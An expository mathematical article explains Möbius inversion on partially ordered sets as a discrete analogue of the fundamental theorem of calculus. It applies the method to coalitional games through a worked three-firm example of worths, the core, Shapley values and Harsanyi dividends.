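# Möbius inversion as a discrete fundamental theorem of calculus, and its use in cooperative game theory

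## What are a coalitional game and a partial order?

Möbius inversion is a method from combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging discrete objects. It recovers separate amounts from their running totals, and it applies to collections in which some items rank above others while some pairs have no ranking. In *On the Foundations of Combinatorial Theory I. Theory of Möbius Functions*, Rota (1964) presented it as the analogue for such collections of the fundamental theorem of calculus, which recovers a function from its integral. The method is also used in cooperative game theory, where the totals are the sums that groups of players can earn together.

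### A game with three firms

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on several people at once. In most of game theory, the actors are individual players who each choose moves. In the cooperative branch, the actors are coalitions, meaning groups of players (Serrano 2007, *Cooperative Games*). Theorists start from what each coalition can obtain and study what each player should, or will, end up with. The theory is usually dated to 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*.

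In this example, firm A is a dairy, firm B is a bakery, and firm C is a haulier with refrigerated lorries and no goods of its own. Their yearly profits, in millions of euros, depend on which firms work together.

| Coalition | What its members can do | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| A | sell cheese in one town | 6 |
| B | sell bread in one town | 4 |
| C | nothing, for want of a load | 0 |
| AB | sell cheese and bread through shared shops | 16 |
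| AC | sell cheese in distant cities as well | 12 |
| BC | sell bread in one town, since it goes stale on the road | 4 |
| ABC | run the shops and the lorries, with only so much cheese for both | 19 |

This table specifies a complete coalitional game. A coalitional game consists of a finite set N of players and a rule v that gives each coalition S ⊆ N a number v(S), its worth, with v(∅) = 0 for the empty coalition. AB is short for {A, B}, so v(AB) = 16. The coalition of all players is called the grand coalition. With n players there are 2ⁿ coalitions, including the empty one, so this game has eight.

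The literature often uses the term "TU-game", where TU stands for transferable utility. *Null player neutrality in TU-games* (2026) describes the setting as one in which players generate value by cooperating and can transfer that value freely among themselves. A single number can sum up what AB achieves only because the dairy and the bakery can split the 16 million euros however they like, with each euro one gives up going to the other. When players cannot transfer value this way, Serrano's more general definition gives each coalition a set of possible payoff lists.

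Giving each coalition a single number also assumes that its worth doesn't depend on how outsiders group together. The dairy's worth must be 6 whether or not the bakery and the haulier team up. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), the mathematician Lloyd Shapley described v(S) as what the members of S can be sure of winning whatever everyone else does. He warned that if outsiders could hurt S only by doing themselves great harm, a worth that allows for their worst threats is too pessimistic.

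A rule can define the worths of coalitions without listing them one by one. In one of Shapley's examples, a landlord owns a cornfield and the other players are landless peasants. A coalition without the landlord is worth nothing, and a coalition of the landlord and k peasants is worth f(k), the value of the crop that k peasants can raise. In another, some players hold one left glove each and others hold one right glove each. A pair sells for a dollar and an unpaired glove for nothing, so a coalition's worth in dollars is the number of pairs it can assemble. *Möbius transforms and Shapley values for vector-valued functions on weighted directed acyclic multigraphs* (Forré and Jansma, 2025) does not require worths to be positive or larger coalitions to earn more.

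### How to divide 19

If all three firms cooperate, they make 19 in total. Separately they would make 6 + 4 + 0 = 10, so cooperation adds 9. The total then has to be divided among the firms. One reasonable requirement, which game theorists call efficiency, is that the three shares add up to exactly 19.

Equal shares of 6⅓ are efficient, but they give the dairy and the bakery only 12⅔ together, and the two could make 16 without the haulier. The core is the set of efficient divisions that give every coalition at least what it can earn by itself. *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (2026) calls it the main solution concept for cooperative games. In this example, the haulier can get at most 3 in the core, because the dairy and the bakery must keep their 16, and by the same reasoning the bakery can get at most 7. The core includes both shares of 15, 4 and 0 for the dairy, the bakery and the haulier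 and shares of 9, 7 and 3, so the dairy's income can differ by 6 million from one core division to another.

One option is to pay each firm for what it adds. The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S that does not include i is the change in worth when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Each firm has four marginal contributions, one for each coalition it could join, including the empty one.

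| Firm | Joining nobody | Joining one other firm | Joining both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 12 with B, 12 with C | 15 |
| B | 4 | 10 with A, 4 with C | 7 |
| C | 0 | 6 with A, 0 with B | 3 |

The haulier's row shows why "what a firm adds" is ambiguous. Its lorries add 6 to the dairy alone, nothing to the bakery alone, and 3 to the two together, because their shared shops already take part of the cheese. Paying each firm what it adds to the other two would cost 15 + 7 + 3 = 25, which is 6 more than the three firms earn together. Paying each firm what it earns alone would distribute only 10.

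Contributions do add up properly if the firms arrive one at a time. In the order A, B, C they add 6, 10 and 3, which makes 19. In the order C, B, A the haulier adds 0, the bakery 4 and the dairy 15, and the sum is 19 again. This is no accident. Written out for the first order, the sum is

(v(A) − v(∅)) + (v(AB) − v(A)) + (v(ABC) − v(AB)),

and everything cancels except v(ABC) − v(∅). Stern and Tettenhorst (2017), in *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game*, compare the cancellation to a line integral that depends only on its endpoints. So any order of arrival produces an efficient division. The trouble is that the dairy gets 6 in one order and 15 in another, and nothing in the game favours either order. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over all of them.

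### Coalitions as a partial order

The eight coalitions are ordered by membership, regardless of how much they earn. One coalition lies below another when all its members belong to the other. A lies below AB, and AB lies below ABC. Neither A nor BC lies below the other, even though A earns 6 and BC earns 4, because neither contains the other.

A set with an order of this kind is a partially ordered set, or poset. Britz and Cameron, in *Posets*, give three conditions for the relation "x ≤ y":

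- every element satisfies x ≤ x;
- if x ≤ y and y ≤ x, then x and y are the same element;
- if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z.

In a partial order, some pairs of elements may be incomparable. Britz and Cameron illustrate this with products judged on several attributes. One product ranks above another if it is better on every attribute, so two products are incomparable if each is better on at least one. When whole numbers are ordered by divisibility, 2 and 3 both lie below 6, but they are incomparable because neither divides the other.

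An order is total when every two elements are comparable, and a chain is any subset of a poset on which the order is total. The numbers 0 < 1 < 2 < 3 form a chain. The set of all coalitions is not a chain, but it contains chains such as ∅ < A < AB < ABC, which represents the firms arriving in the order A, B, C. There are six chains of this length, one for each order in which the three firms can arrive.

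An element y of a poset covers x if x lies below y and nothing lies strictly between them. AB covers A, but ABC does not cover A because AB and AC lie between them. Some infinite orders have no covering pairs. For example, no fraction covers another, because there is a third between any two. In a finite poset, however, the covering pairs determine the entire order, because x lies below y exactly when a series of covering steps leads up from x to y. A Hasse diagram therefore draws each element as a point and only the covering pairs as lines, with the larger element of each pair higher on the page.

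For 0 < 1 < 2 < 3, the diagram is four points in a vertical column, joined by three lines. For the coalitions, the empty coalition is at the bottom, the single firms A, B and C are in a row above it, the pairs AB, AC and BC are above them, and ABC is at the top. Twelve lines join these eight points to form a cube balanced on one corner. Each edge represents one firm joining one coalition, so the twelve marginal contributions in the table above correspond one-to-one to the edges. Each set of four parallel edges represents the same firm joining different coalitions. An order of arrival is a path along three edges from the bottom corner to the top.

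The cube appears because each firm is either out or in. These two states form a chain of two elements, with "out" below "in", and the product of the three firms' chains is a cube. With n players, the product is an n-dimensional cube with 2ⁿ corners and n·2ⁿ⁻¹ edges. For ten players, that is 1,024 corners and 5,120 edges.

This poset is also a lattice, which means that every two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. For the coalitions AB and AC, the least upper bound is their union ABC, the smallest coalition that contains both, and the greatest lower bound is their intersection A, the largest coalition contained in both. The subsets of a finite set, ordered by inclusion, form a Boolean lattice. Grabisch and Lange, in *Games on lattices, multichoice games and the Shapley value*, describe an ordinary coalitional game as a function on a Boolean lattice that takes the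 value 0 at the bottom element. A finite chain is a simpler lattice, in which the least upper bound of two numbers is the larger one.

Not every poset is a lattice. Suppose there is a fourth firm, D, and the law permits only the coalitions A, B, ABC and ABD. ABC and ABD both contain A and B, but neither contains the other, so A and B have no least upper bound.

### Running totals

Now attach an amount f(x) to every element x of a finite poset, and let each element collect its own amount together with the amounts of everything below it. The result is a running total:

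g(x) = Σ f(y), where the sum runs over all y ≤ x.

On the chain 0 < 1 < 2 < 3, this is a running total. If the amounts are 5, 2, 7 and 1, the totals are 5, 7, 14 and 15. On the cube, the total at AB is f(∅) + f(A) + f(B) + f(AB), which excludes f(C) because C does not lie below AB. The totals depend on the order as well as the amounts. If every amount is 1, the totals are 1, 2, 3 and 4 along the chain, but 1, 2, 4 and 8 for corners at successive levels of the cube.

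Putting the coalitions in a single line would distort their totals. Any finite partial order can be extended to a total one, so the coalitions could be listed as ∅, A, B, C, AB, AC, BC, ABC, for example. But a running total along that line would include the haulier's amount in the total for AB, a coalition to which the haulier does not belong. Rota had this kind of distortion in mind when he argued that forcing a collection into a line can be unnatural, and that working with its existing order is often more effective. He found that a surprising variety of counting problems amounted to undoing a sum over a partially ordered set. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Möbius inversion* defines the subject as a method for inverting such sums.

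The worths in a coalitional game can be read the same way. *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems* (2024) gives the example of shoes: a pair may be worth more than twice the price of one shoe, so part of its value belongs to the pair and to neither shoe alone. For the firms, suppose each possible group has an account holding only the income that takes exactly that group to produce. The worth of AB is then the sum of the dairy's account, the bakery's account and their joint account. The worth of ABC is the sum of all the accounts. Some accounts may be negative, as when shops and lorries compete for the same cheese.

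Nobody has seen these accounts, however. The firms know only the seven worths and that v(∅) = 0. That gives eight totals for eight unknown amounts, but an equal count does not by itself guarantee that a solution exists or is unique.

In the chain, only the total at 2 lies directly below 3, but in the cube, three totals lie directly below ABC, at AB, AC and BC, and they overlap. The dairy's own amount, for example, is in the totals for both AB and AC. Subtracting all three from the total at ABC therefore removes each single firm's amount twice, although it was included only once. Some other combination of the totals might leave exactly one amount. If so, we would like a way to find the right weights for any finite poset from the order alone.

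## In what sense is Möbius inversion a fundamental theorem of calculus?

Every list of totals on a finite poset comes from exactly one list of amounts, because we can compute the amounts from the bottom up with only one possible value at each step. If an element has nothing below it, its amount equals its total. For any other element x, the amount is the total at x minus the amounts of all elements below x, which are already known.

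For the dairy and the bakery, f(∅) = g(∅), f(A) = g(A) − g(∅) and f(B) = g(B) − g(∅). Then

f(AB) = g(AB) − f(A) − f(B) − f(∅) = g(AB) − g(A) − g(B) + g(∅).

The last expression contains only totals, and its weights of 1, −1, −1 and 1 do not depend on the profits. In his 1964 paper, Rota obtained such weights for posets in general by treating summation as a kind of multiplication and then inverting it.

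### Summation as multiplication

Rota worked with functions of two elements instead of one. Each such function α gives a number α(x, y) to every pair with x ≤ y, and 0 to every other pair. Together these functions make up the incidence algebra of the poset. Adding two of them means adding their values. Their product is

(αβ)(x, y) = Σ α(x, z)β(z, y), where the sum runs over all z with x ≤ z ≤ y.

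The interval [x, y] consists of the elements between x and y, including x and y. Rota required every interval to be finite, so the sum has finitely many terms. The poset can still be infinite, as the whole numbers are.

This product is matrix multiplication in another notation. *Partially Ordered Sets and their Möbius Functions I* (Sagan, 2014) writes each function as a square matrix with one row and one column per element. It lists lower elements before higher ones, so all entries below the diagonal are 0.

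The delta function δ(x, y) is 1 when x = y and 0 otherwise. It behaves like the number 1 in the algebra, since multiplying by it changes nothing. The zeta function ζ(x, y) is 1 whenever x ≤ y. In the product ζζ, every z in the interval [x, y] contributes 1 × 1, so ζζ(x, y) is the number of elements in the interval. That is 4 for the interval from 0 to 3 on a chain, and 8 for the interval from ∅ to ABC on the cube.

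The zeta function also produces running totals. Since ζ(y, x) is 1 for the elements at or below x and 0 for all others,

g(x) = Σ f(y)ζ(y, x).

Undoing a running total therefore means undoing multiplication by ζ. Sagan shows that a function in the incidence algebra of a finite poset has an inverse exactly when none of its diagonal values α(x, x) is 0, and ζ has a 1 in every diagonal place. Its inverse is the Möbius function μ. Rota built it up recursively, from small intervals to larger ones:

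- μ(x, x) = 1;
- μ(x, y) = −Σ μ(x, z) for x < y, where the sum runs over all z with x ≤ z < y.

In other words, the weights μ(x, z) add up to 0 as z ranges over any interval [x, y] with x < y. Every weight is an integer, because the rule uses only addition and subtraction. The rule doesn't use the amounts, so the weights depend only on the order.

A small lattice shows the recursion at work. Take a bottom element 0, three incomparable elements a, b and c above it, and a top element 1 above those. Then μ(0, 0) = 1, each of μ(0, a), μ(0, b) and μ(0, c) is −1, and μ(0, 1) = −(1 − 1 − 1 − 1) = 2. The amount at the top is

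f(1) = g(1) − g(a) − g(b) − g(c) + 2g(0).

The 2 comes from counting the bottom element's amount. The top total includes it once, and subtracting the three middle totals removes it three times, so it must be added back twice. The partitions of three players form a lattice of this shape, and they matter when a coalition's worth depends on how outsiders group together.

There is also a formula for μ without recursion, which Philip Hall had found by counting and which Rota reproved in a few lines. Write ζ = δ + η, where η(x, y) is 1 only when x lies strictly below y. The familiar series 1/(1 + t) = 1 − t + t² − … then becomes

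μ = δ − η + η² − η³ + …

ηᵏ(x, y) is the number of strictly increasing chains from x to y with k steps. Chains in a finite interval have bounded length, so the series for any given pair has only finitely many nonzero terms. From ∅ to ABC there is one chain with one step, six with two steps and six with three. The weight is therefore −1 + 6 − 6 = −1.

### The inversion formula

Now suppose that g(x) = Σ f(y) over all y ≤ x, for every x. The Möbius inversion formula is

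f(x) = Σ g(y)μ(y, x), over all y ≤ x.

Rota's proof is a substitution. Replace each g(y) on the right by the sum that defines it, which gives

Σ g(y)μ(y, x) = Σ Σ f(z)ζ(z, y)μ(y, x), over all y ≤ x and all z.

Changing the order of summation then gives each amount f(z) a single coefficient, Σ ζ(z, y)μ(y, x), which is the product ζμ evaluated at (z, x). Since μ is the inverse of ζ, this coefficient equals δ(z, x), which is 1 for z = x and 0 for every other z, so the whole sum equals f(x).

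The recursion gives μζ = δ, while the proof uses ζμ = δ. These are equivalent because a one-sided inverse of a square matrix is always two-sided. Ardila (2014), in *Algebraic and geometric methods in enumerative combinatorics*, reduces the theorem to μ = ζ⁻¹.

Rota credited August Möbius with the divisor case of the formula, in 1832. The first coherent general version, with some unnecessary assumptions, was Louis Weisner's, which Sagan dates to 1935. Philip Hall found it independently soon afterwards, and Morgan Ward then stated it in full generality. Rota thought it strange that none of them had followed up what the formula meant for counting. This mattered to him because mathematicians had long used inclusion–exclusion, which counts a union of overlapping sets by adding their sizes, subtracting the overlaps, adding back the triple overlaps and so on, but had difficulty noticing when a problem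 had this form. The ménage problem, for example, asks how many ways couples can sit around a table, men and women alternating, with nobody next to their own partner. According to Rota, fifty-five years passed between Arthur Cayley's attempts on it and 1934, when Jacques Touchard recognised the pattern. In *Poset Topology*, Wachs credits Rota's paper with first showing what the Möbius function could do in combinatorics.

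The same argument works with the order reversed. In *A Categorical Approach to Möbius Inversion via Derived Functors*, Elchesen and Patel (2024) distinguish a lower inversion, for sums over everything below an element, from an upper one, for sums over everything above it. Inclusion–exclusion is an upper inversion. Suppose a town has 100 households, of which 60 buy from the dairy, 50 from the bakery and 30 from both. The 60 is a total because it includes the households that also buy from the bakery. Inverting the totals gives 100 − 60 − 50 + 30 = 20 households that buy from neither.

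### On a chain, inversion is subtraction

The connection with calculus is easiest to see on the chain 0 < 1 < 2 < 3. The recursion gives μ(n, n) = 1 and μ(n − 1, n) = −1. One step further down, μ(n − 2, n) = −(1 − 1) = 0, and all later weights are 0 as well. The inversion formula therefore shrinks to

f(n) = g(n) − g(n − 1), with f(0) = g(0).

Here it is with totals of 3, 5, 4 and 9:

| Element | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
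|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total g | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Calculation | 3 | 5 − 3 | 4 − 5 | 9 − 4 |
| Amount f | 3 | 2 | −1 | 5 |

Adding the amounts up again gives 3, 5, 4 and 9. An ordinary derivative is the limit of (g(x) − g(x − h))/h as h shrinks to 0. On a chain of whole numbers the smallest step is 1, so we set h = 1 instead of taking the limit. The quotient is then the difference g(x) − g(x − 1), and a sum replaces the integral.

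Rota gave this case as an example and called it the discrete analogue of the fundamental theorem of calculus. For general posets he wrote of a "difference calculus", in which the Möbius function is an analogue of the "difference operator". He meant the forward difference g(n + 1) − g(n), whereas the formula above contains the backward difference g(n) − g(n − 1). The two give the same numbers, one place apart. The phrase "combinatorial derivative" doesn't appear in his paper. The word "derivatives" occurs there only in the bibliography, in the title of a work on "numerical derivatives" that N. V. Bougaïev published in Moscow between 1870 and 1873. Bougaïev, who also published *Definite number integrals with respect to divisors* in 1895, was using such vocabulary long before Rota's theory.

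### From the chain to the cube

The cube of coalitions is a product of chains, one for each firm. The product theorem turns this into a formula for the weights. If P and Q are posets, then in the product P × Q

μ((p, q), (p′, q′)) = μ(p, p′) × μ(q, q′).

Rota left out the proof as immediate, and Sagan supplies it. The recursion determines μ completely, so it is enough to check that the right-hand side satisfies it. The sum of the right-hand side over an interval of P × Q is the product of a sum over an interval of P and a sum over an interval of Q. Each factor is 1 if its interval has a single element and 0 otherwise, so the product is 1 when the two endpoints agree in both coordinates and 0 otherwise, which is the condition that defines μ on P × Q.

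On a single firm's chain, μ is 1 from "out" to "out" and from "in" to "in", and −1 from "out" to "in". For coalitions S ⊆ T, each firm that belongs to T and not to S therefore contributes a factor of −1, and every other firm contributes 1. So

μ(S, T) = (−1)^(|T|−|S|),

where |S| is the number of members of S. The weight is 1 if T has an even number of extra members and −1 if it has an odd number. The inversion formula on a Boolean lattice becomes

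f(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|S|) g(S), over all S ⊆ T.

This answers the question of how to isolate the amount at ABC from overlapping totals. Start with the total at ABC, subtract the totals of the three pairs, add the totals of the three single firms and subtract the total at ∅. The dairy's own amount appears in the totals for ABC, AB, AC and A, with signs +, −, − and +, so it cancels. With the firms' worths as totals,

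f(ABC) = 19 − 16 − 12 − 4 + 6 + 4 + 0 − 0 = −3.

For the pairs, f(AB) = 16 − 6 − 4 + 0 = 6 and f(AC) = 12 − 6 − 0 + 0 = 6.

The theorem applies equally to longer chains. Suppose the haulier keeps a table in which g(i, j) is the number of deliveries that carried at most i pallets and went at most j hundred kilometres, with the distance rounded up. The number that carried exactly i pallets and went exactly j hundred kilometres is

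f(i, j) = g(i, j) − g(i − 1, j) − g(i, j − 1) + g(i − 1, j − 1).

The counterpart in calculus of the Möbius inverse on a cube with n players is a mixed partial derivative, taken once in each of n variables, so calling the inverse a "derivative" is slightly misleading. With two variables, if G(s, t) accumulates a density over all values up to s and up to t, then differentiating G once with respect to s and once with respect to t recovers the density.

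The Möbius function got its name from the case of divisibility. The divisors of 18 = 2 × 3², ordered by divisibility, form the product of a two-element chain (1, 2) and a three-element chain (1, 3, 9). By the product theorem, μ(d, n) depends only on n/d. It is (−1)ᵏ if n/d is a product of k different primes, and 0 if a square larger than 1 divides n/d. As Ardila explains, this formula yields Euler's totient φ(n), which counts the numbers from 1 to n that share no factor with n except 1. The totients of all divisors of n add up to n, so inversion gives φ(18) = 18 − 9 − 6 + 3 = 6, and the six numbers are 1, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17. The name "zeta function" also comes from divisibility. Rota showed that in this order ζ corresponds to the Riemann zeta function, and its inverse μ corresponds to a classical series for 1/ζ(s).

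### Two things called a derivative

The function f that inversion recovers from g has one value for each element. It is the Möbius inverse of g, and many papers call it the Möbius transform. Several also call it a derivative. *The Möbius transform on symmetric ordered structures and its application to capacities* (2007) calls g the "primitive" of f, and f the derivative of g "in some sense". According to *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025), researchers often regard applying μ as a "generalised discrete derivative". Elchesen and Patel write the Möbius inverse with the symbol ∂.

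A different object goes by nearly the same name. In *Faith-Shap* (2022), a paper on interactions between the inputs of a model, the discrete derivative of v has two arguments: a group S that is joining and a coalition T that is already there. For one player it is that player's marginal contribution to T. For two players it is the change in one player's marginal contribution when the other joins first. For the dairy and the bakery joining the haulier, for example,

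Δ_AB v(C) = v(ABC) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(C) = 19 − 12 − 4 + 0 = 3.

If the haulier is absent, the same calculation gives v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅) = 6. The discrete derivative thus depends on the coalition the players join as well as on which players are joining, while the Möbius inverse has a single value at AB.

Grabisch and Labreuche (2007), in *Derivative of functions over lattices*, worked out how the two are related, and did so for a class of lattices that includes chains as well as Boolean lattices. Their building blocks are the join-irreducible elements, meaning elements other than the bottom that are not least upper bounds of other elements. Among coalitions these are the single players. On a chain, every element except 0 is join-irreducible. Writing x ∨ i for the least upper bound, or join, of x and i, they define the derivative in the direction of a join-irreducible i as

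Δ_i g(x) = g(x ∨ i) − g(x).

For a general element y, they split y into the fewest join-irreducible elements whose join is y, and take the differences one after another. If there are n such elements, then the interval [x, x ∨ y] may or may not be a Boolean lattice with 2ⁿ elements. Their theorem covers the case in which it is:

Δ_y g(x) = Σ f(z), over all z in the interval [y, x ∨ y].

The proof starts with a single join-irreducible i. The total at x ∨ i minus the total at x is the sum of the amounts of the elements below x ∨ i but not below x. When the interval is Boolean, these are exactly the elements from i up to x ∨ i. Each further difference then removes from the interval the elements that do not lie above the new direction. In the three-firm game, the theorem gives Δ_AB v(C) = f(AB) + f(ABC) = 6 − 3 = 3, as above.

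The formula can fail without the Boolean condition. On the chain with totals 3, 5, 4 and 9, the derivative at 0 in the direction of 2 is g(2) − g(0) = 4 − 3 = 1, but the interval [2, 0 ∨ 2] contains only the element 2, whose amount is −1. The formula fails because [0, 2] has three elements, while a Boolean lattice with one direction has two, so the difference g(2) − g(0) also includes the amount at 1. At 1, the derivative in the direction of 2 is g(2) − g(1) = −1, and the formula holds.

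For coalitions every interval is Boolean, so the theorem always applies. If nobody is present at the start, the interval on the right shrinks to one element and

Δ_S v(∅) = f(S).

The Möbius inverse is therefore the discrete derivative at the empty coalition, and the discrete derivative anywhere else is a sum of Möbius inverses. The formula v(S) = Σ f(T), over all T ⊆ S, resembles a Taylor series, which rebuilds a function from its derivatives at one point. The sum is exactly the Taylor series of the multilinear extension, a smooth function that agrees with v at the corners of the cube.

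### Testing the analogy

The fundamental theorem of calculus has two halves: integrating a function and then differentiating the result returns the function, and differentiating a function and then integrating returns it up to a constant. On a finite poset, the two halves are the equations ζμ = δ and μζ = δ. The first means that summing any amounts into totals and then inverting the totals recovers the amounts. The second means that inverting any totals and then summing recovers the totals. Neither result requires smoothness or continuity, so the worths can be any numbers.

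Möbius inversion on a finite poset has no separate constant of integration because the value of f at the bottom element includes it. On a chain, adding 7 to every total g(n) leaves the differences between neighbours unchanged but raises f(0) by 7. Sagan and Ardila get the same result by setting g(−1) = 0 by convention, so that the rule f(n) = g(n) − g(n − 1) also covers n = 0.

Without a bottom element, the constant is lost. If g(n) = 7 for every integer n, negative ones included, then every difference is 0, and summing the differences gives 0 instead of 7. The running total can also be infinite, as it is when f(n) = 1 for every integer. Rota therefore added a boundary condition to his theorem, requiring an element p such that f(x) is 0 unless x ≥ p. Every sum then starts at p and has finitely many nonzero terms.

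Evaluating a definite integral also carries over, though it takes more terms. In calculus, the integral of a derivative from a to b is g(b) − g(a). *The Fast Möbius Transform* (2024) defines the integral of a function over a poset as its sum over an interval. On a chain, the amounts in [a, b] add up to g(b) − g(a − 1). On the cube, the amounts in the interval from A to ABC are 6, 6, 6 and −3, which add up to 15. This equals g(ABC) − g(BC) = 19 − 4, the dairy's marginal contribution to the other two firms, rather than g(ABC) − g(A) = 19 − 6 = 13. In general, Grabisch and Labreuche's theorem gives the sum of the amounts over the interval from S to T as an alternating sum of totals, over all coalitions within T that contain every member of T outside S. If S has k members, there are 2ᵏ such totals. Similarly, finding the mass in a rectangle in the plane from a cumulative function takes the function's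 values at the four corners.

A more serious difference is that the Möbius inverse is not always local. The derivative of an ordinary function at a point depends only on values arbitrarily close to that point. On a chain, the Möbius inverse at n depends only on the totals at n and n − 1. But at the grand coalition of a three-player game, it depends on the totals of all eight coalitions, including the empty one. With ten players, it depends on all 1,024 totals, each with a nonzero weight.

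Ardila's formula for distributive lattices explains these numbers. The elements of a distributive lattice behave like sets under union and intersection. Chains, Boolean lattices and divisor lattices are all distributive. If an element covers k others, exactly 2ᵏ totals have nonzero weights in the formula for its amount. An element of a chain covers at most one other, so its formula has at most two terms. An entry in the haulier's table covers at most two others, so its formula has at most four terms. The grand coalition of n players covers n coalitions, one for each player who could leave, so its formula has 2ⁿ terms.

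In all these lattices, the inverse at an element involves only the cube directly beneath it. In a grid with long sides, this cube is a tiny part of the lattice. In a coalitional game, each player is either out or in, so the cube directly beneath the grand coalition is the entire lattice.

Signs also behave differently on the cube. A rising function of one variable never has a negative derivative, and on a chain, totals that never fall have no negative amounts above the bottom. But in the three-firm game, the amount at ABC is −3 even though no firm ever lowers the worth of a coalition by joining it. A mixed partial derivative can likewise be negative when the function rises in each variable. For example, s + t − st rises in both s and t while both are below 1, but differentiating it once in each variable gives −1. A negative amount at a pair means that each member adds less when the other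 is present, though both may still add something.

Finally, there is the product rule. In calculus, the derivative of gh is g′h + gh′. Suppose now that g and h are totals on a finite lattice, with Möbius inverses f and k. Multiplying out g(x)h(x) gives the sum of f(y)k(z) over all pairs y and z that both lie below x or equal it. Two elements satisfy this condition exactly when their join y ∨ z does. Grouping the pairs by their join therefore displays gh as a running total, and the amount it assigns to x is

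Σ f(y)k(z), over all pairs with y ∨ z = x.

On a chain, the join of two numbers is the larger one, so at least one number in each pair must be n. The sum becomes f(n)h(n) + g(n − 1)k(n), which is the ordinary product rule except that g is evaluated at n − 1 instead of n. For coalitions, the join is the union. Each member of S must belong to the first coalition, the second or both, so a coalition of s players has 3ˢ pairs, which gives 9 for AB and 27 for ABC.

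We can check this by squaring every worth in the three-firm game. The Möbius inverse of the squares at AB is 16² − 6² − 4² + 0² = 204. Pairs that include AB contribute 156 of this, and pairing A with B contributes the other 48, which is 6 × 4 for each of the two orders. The one-variable product rule has no terms like these last two, because it never multiplies one derivative by another. Differentiating a product GH once in s and once in t does produce such terms, (∂G/∂s)(∂H/∂t) + (∂G/∂t)(∂H/∂s), along with terms that contain a mixed derivative of G or of H.

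## What does the inversion recover from a coalitional game?

The inversion recovers the accounts that the three firms could not see. Each account holds the part of a coalition's worth that none of its smaller coalitions accounts for. Game theorists call this amount the coalition's dividend, written a(S). The empty coalition has a dividend of 0, and for every other coalition

a(S) = v(S) − Σ a(T), where the sum runs over all T ⊊ S.

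A single firm's dividend is therefore its own worth, and a pair's dividend is its worth minus the dividends of its two members. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) describes v(S) as a coalition's cumulative worth and the dividend as its incremental worth.

| Coalition | Worth | Dividends of smaller coalitions | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | none | 6 |
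| B | 4 | none | 4 |
| C | 0 | none | 0 |
| AB | 16 | 6 + 4 | 6 |
| AC | 12 | 6 + 0 | 6 |
| BC | 4 | 4 + 0 | 0 |
| ABC | 19 | 6 + 4 + 0 + 6 + 6 + 0 | −3 |

The seven dividends add up to 19. The alternating sum of worths in the inversion formula gives the same numbers without the intermediate steps.

The dairy and the bakery earn 10 separately and 16 together, so a(AB) = 6 is what they gain from sharing the shops. The dairy and the haulier gain another 6 from the lorries. If the three firms kept both gains in full when working together, they would earn 6 + 4 + 6 + 6 = 22. They earn only 19, because the shops and the lorries draw on the same cheese, and a(ABC) = −3 corrects for this overlap. Including the haulier is still worthwhile despite the negative term, since it raises the total from 16 to 19.

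### From Shapley's coefficients to Harsanyi's dividends

Game theorists were using these numbers before Rota published his general theory in 1964. *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) recounts that Shapley showed in 1953 that every game is a unique weighted sum of unanimity games. The weights are the dividends. The unanimity game of a group T, written u_T, gives a worth of 1 to every coalition that contains all of T and 0 to every other.

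The name came from the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1959 interpreted the weights as payments. Each coalition distributes its dividend among its members, and a player's income is the total it collects from all the coalitions it belongs to. The dividends of a coalition S and of all the smaller coalitions within it add up to v(S), so S earns exactly enough to cover them. A negative dividend is a charge that the members share. Harsanyi found that if each coalition divides its dividend equally, every player's income is its Shapley value.

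In 1963 Harsanyi extended the idea to games in which players cannot transfer value freely, so that a coalition has a set of possible payoff lists instead of a single worth to invert. *The Harsanyi Value* (Hart, 1994) sets out a solution in which weights put the players' payoffs on a common scale, and every member of a coalition T receives the same amount, ξ(T), on that scale. A member's weighted payoff in S is the sum of ξ(T) over all coalitions T within S that include that member. The calculation again starts with the smallest coalitions. Once the smaller coalitions have their numbers, ξ(S) must bring the payoffs exactly to the limit of what S can achieve. The weights must also be such that the payoffs in the grand coalition maximise the weighted total.

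With transferable value and equal weights, ξ(T) is a(T) divided by the number of members, so the dairy and the bakery each get 3 at AB. Without transfers, the payoffs are still running totals, but no alternating sum of worths gives the amounts being added. Hart, in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, remarks that Harsanyi's solution for such games came before Shapley's and received much less attention.

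### Dividends as coordinates

A game with n players assigns a number, called a worth, to each of the 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty coalitions. Adding two games coalition by coalition gives another game, and so does multiplying every worth by the same number. The games on a fixed set of players therefore form a vector space, whose dimension *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) gives as 2ⁿ − 1. For three players, the dimension is 7.

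A basis of this space is a set of games from which we can build every other game in exactly one way. The plainest basis consists of the games in which one coalition is worth 1 and all others are worth 0, and in that basis a game's coordinates are its worths. In the basis of unanimity games, the coordinates are the dividends:

v = 6u_A + 4u_B + 6u_AB + 6u_AC − 3u_ABC.

At AC, for example, only u_A and u_AC have the value 1, so v(AC) = 6 + 6 = 12.

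The unanimity games form a basis because the bottom-up calculation finds exactly one list of dividends for every list of worths. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) reaches the same conclusion by counting. The 2ⁿ − 1 unanimity games are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, so they must span the space of games, which has dimension 2ⁿ − 1.

The choice of basis is free, however. Grabisch (2015), in *Bases and transforms of set functions*, shows that bases correspond one-to-one with invertible linear transforms of the worths. The Möbius transform corresponds to the basis of unanimity games. It is a natural choice for studying which group is needed to produce an amount, but the other invertible transforms preserve the same information about the game.

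### Which worths affect a dividend

Suppose the dairy receives a subsidy of 2 million euros, regardless of whom it works with. Every coalition that contains the dairy is then worth 2 more, so the subsidy adds 2u_A to the game and changes only a(A), from 6 to 8. In general, the dividends of groups with two or more members do not depend on what each player would earn regardless of whom it works with, so they isolate the effects of cooperation.

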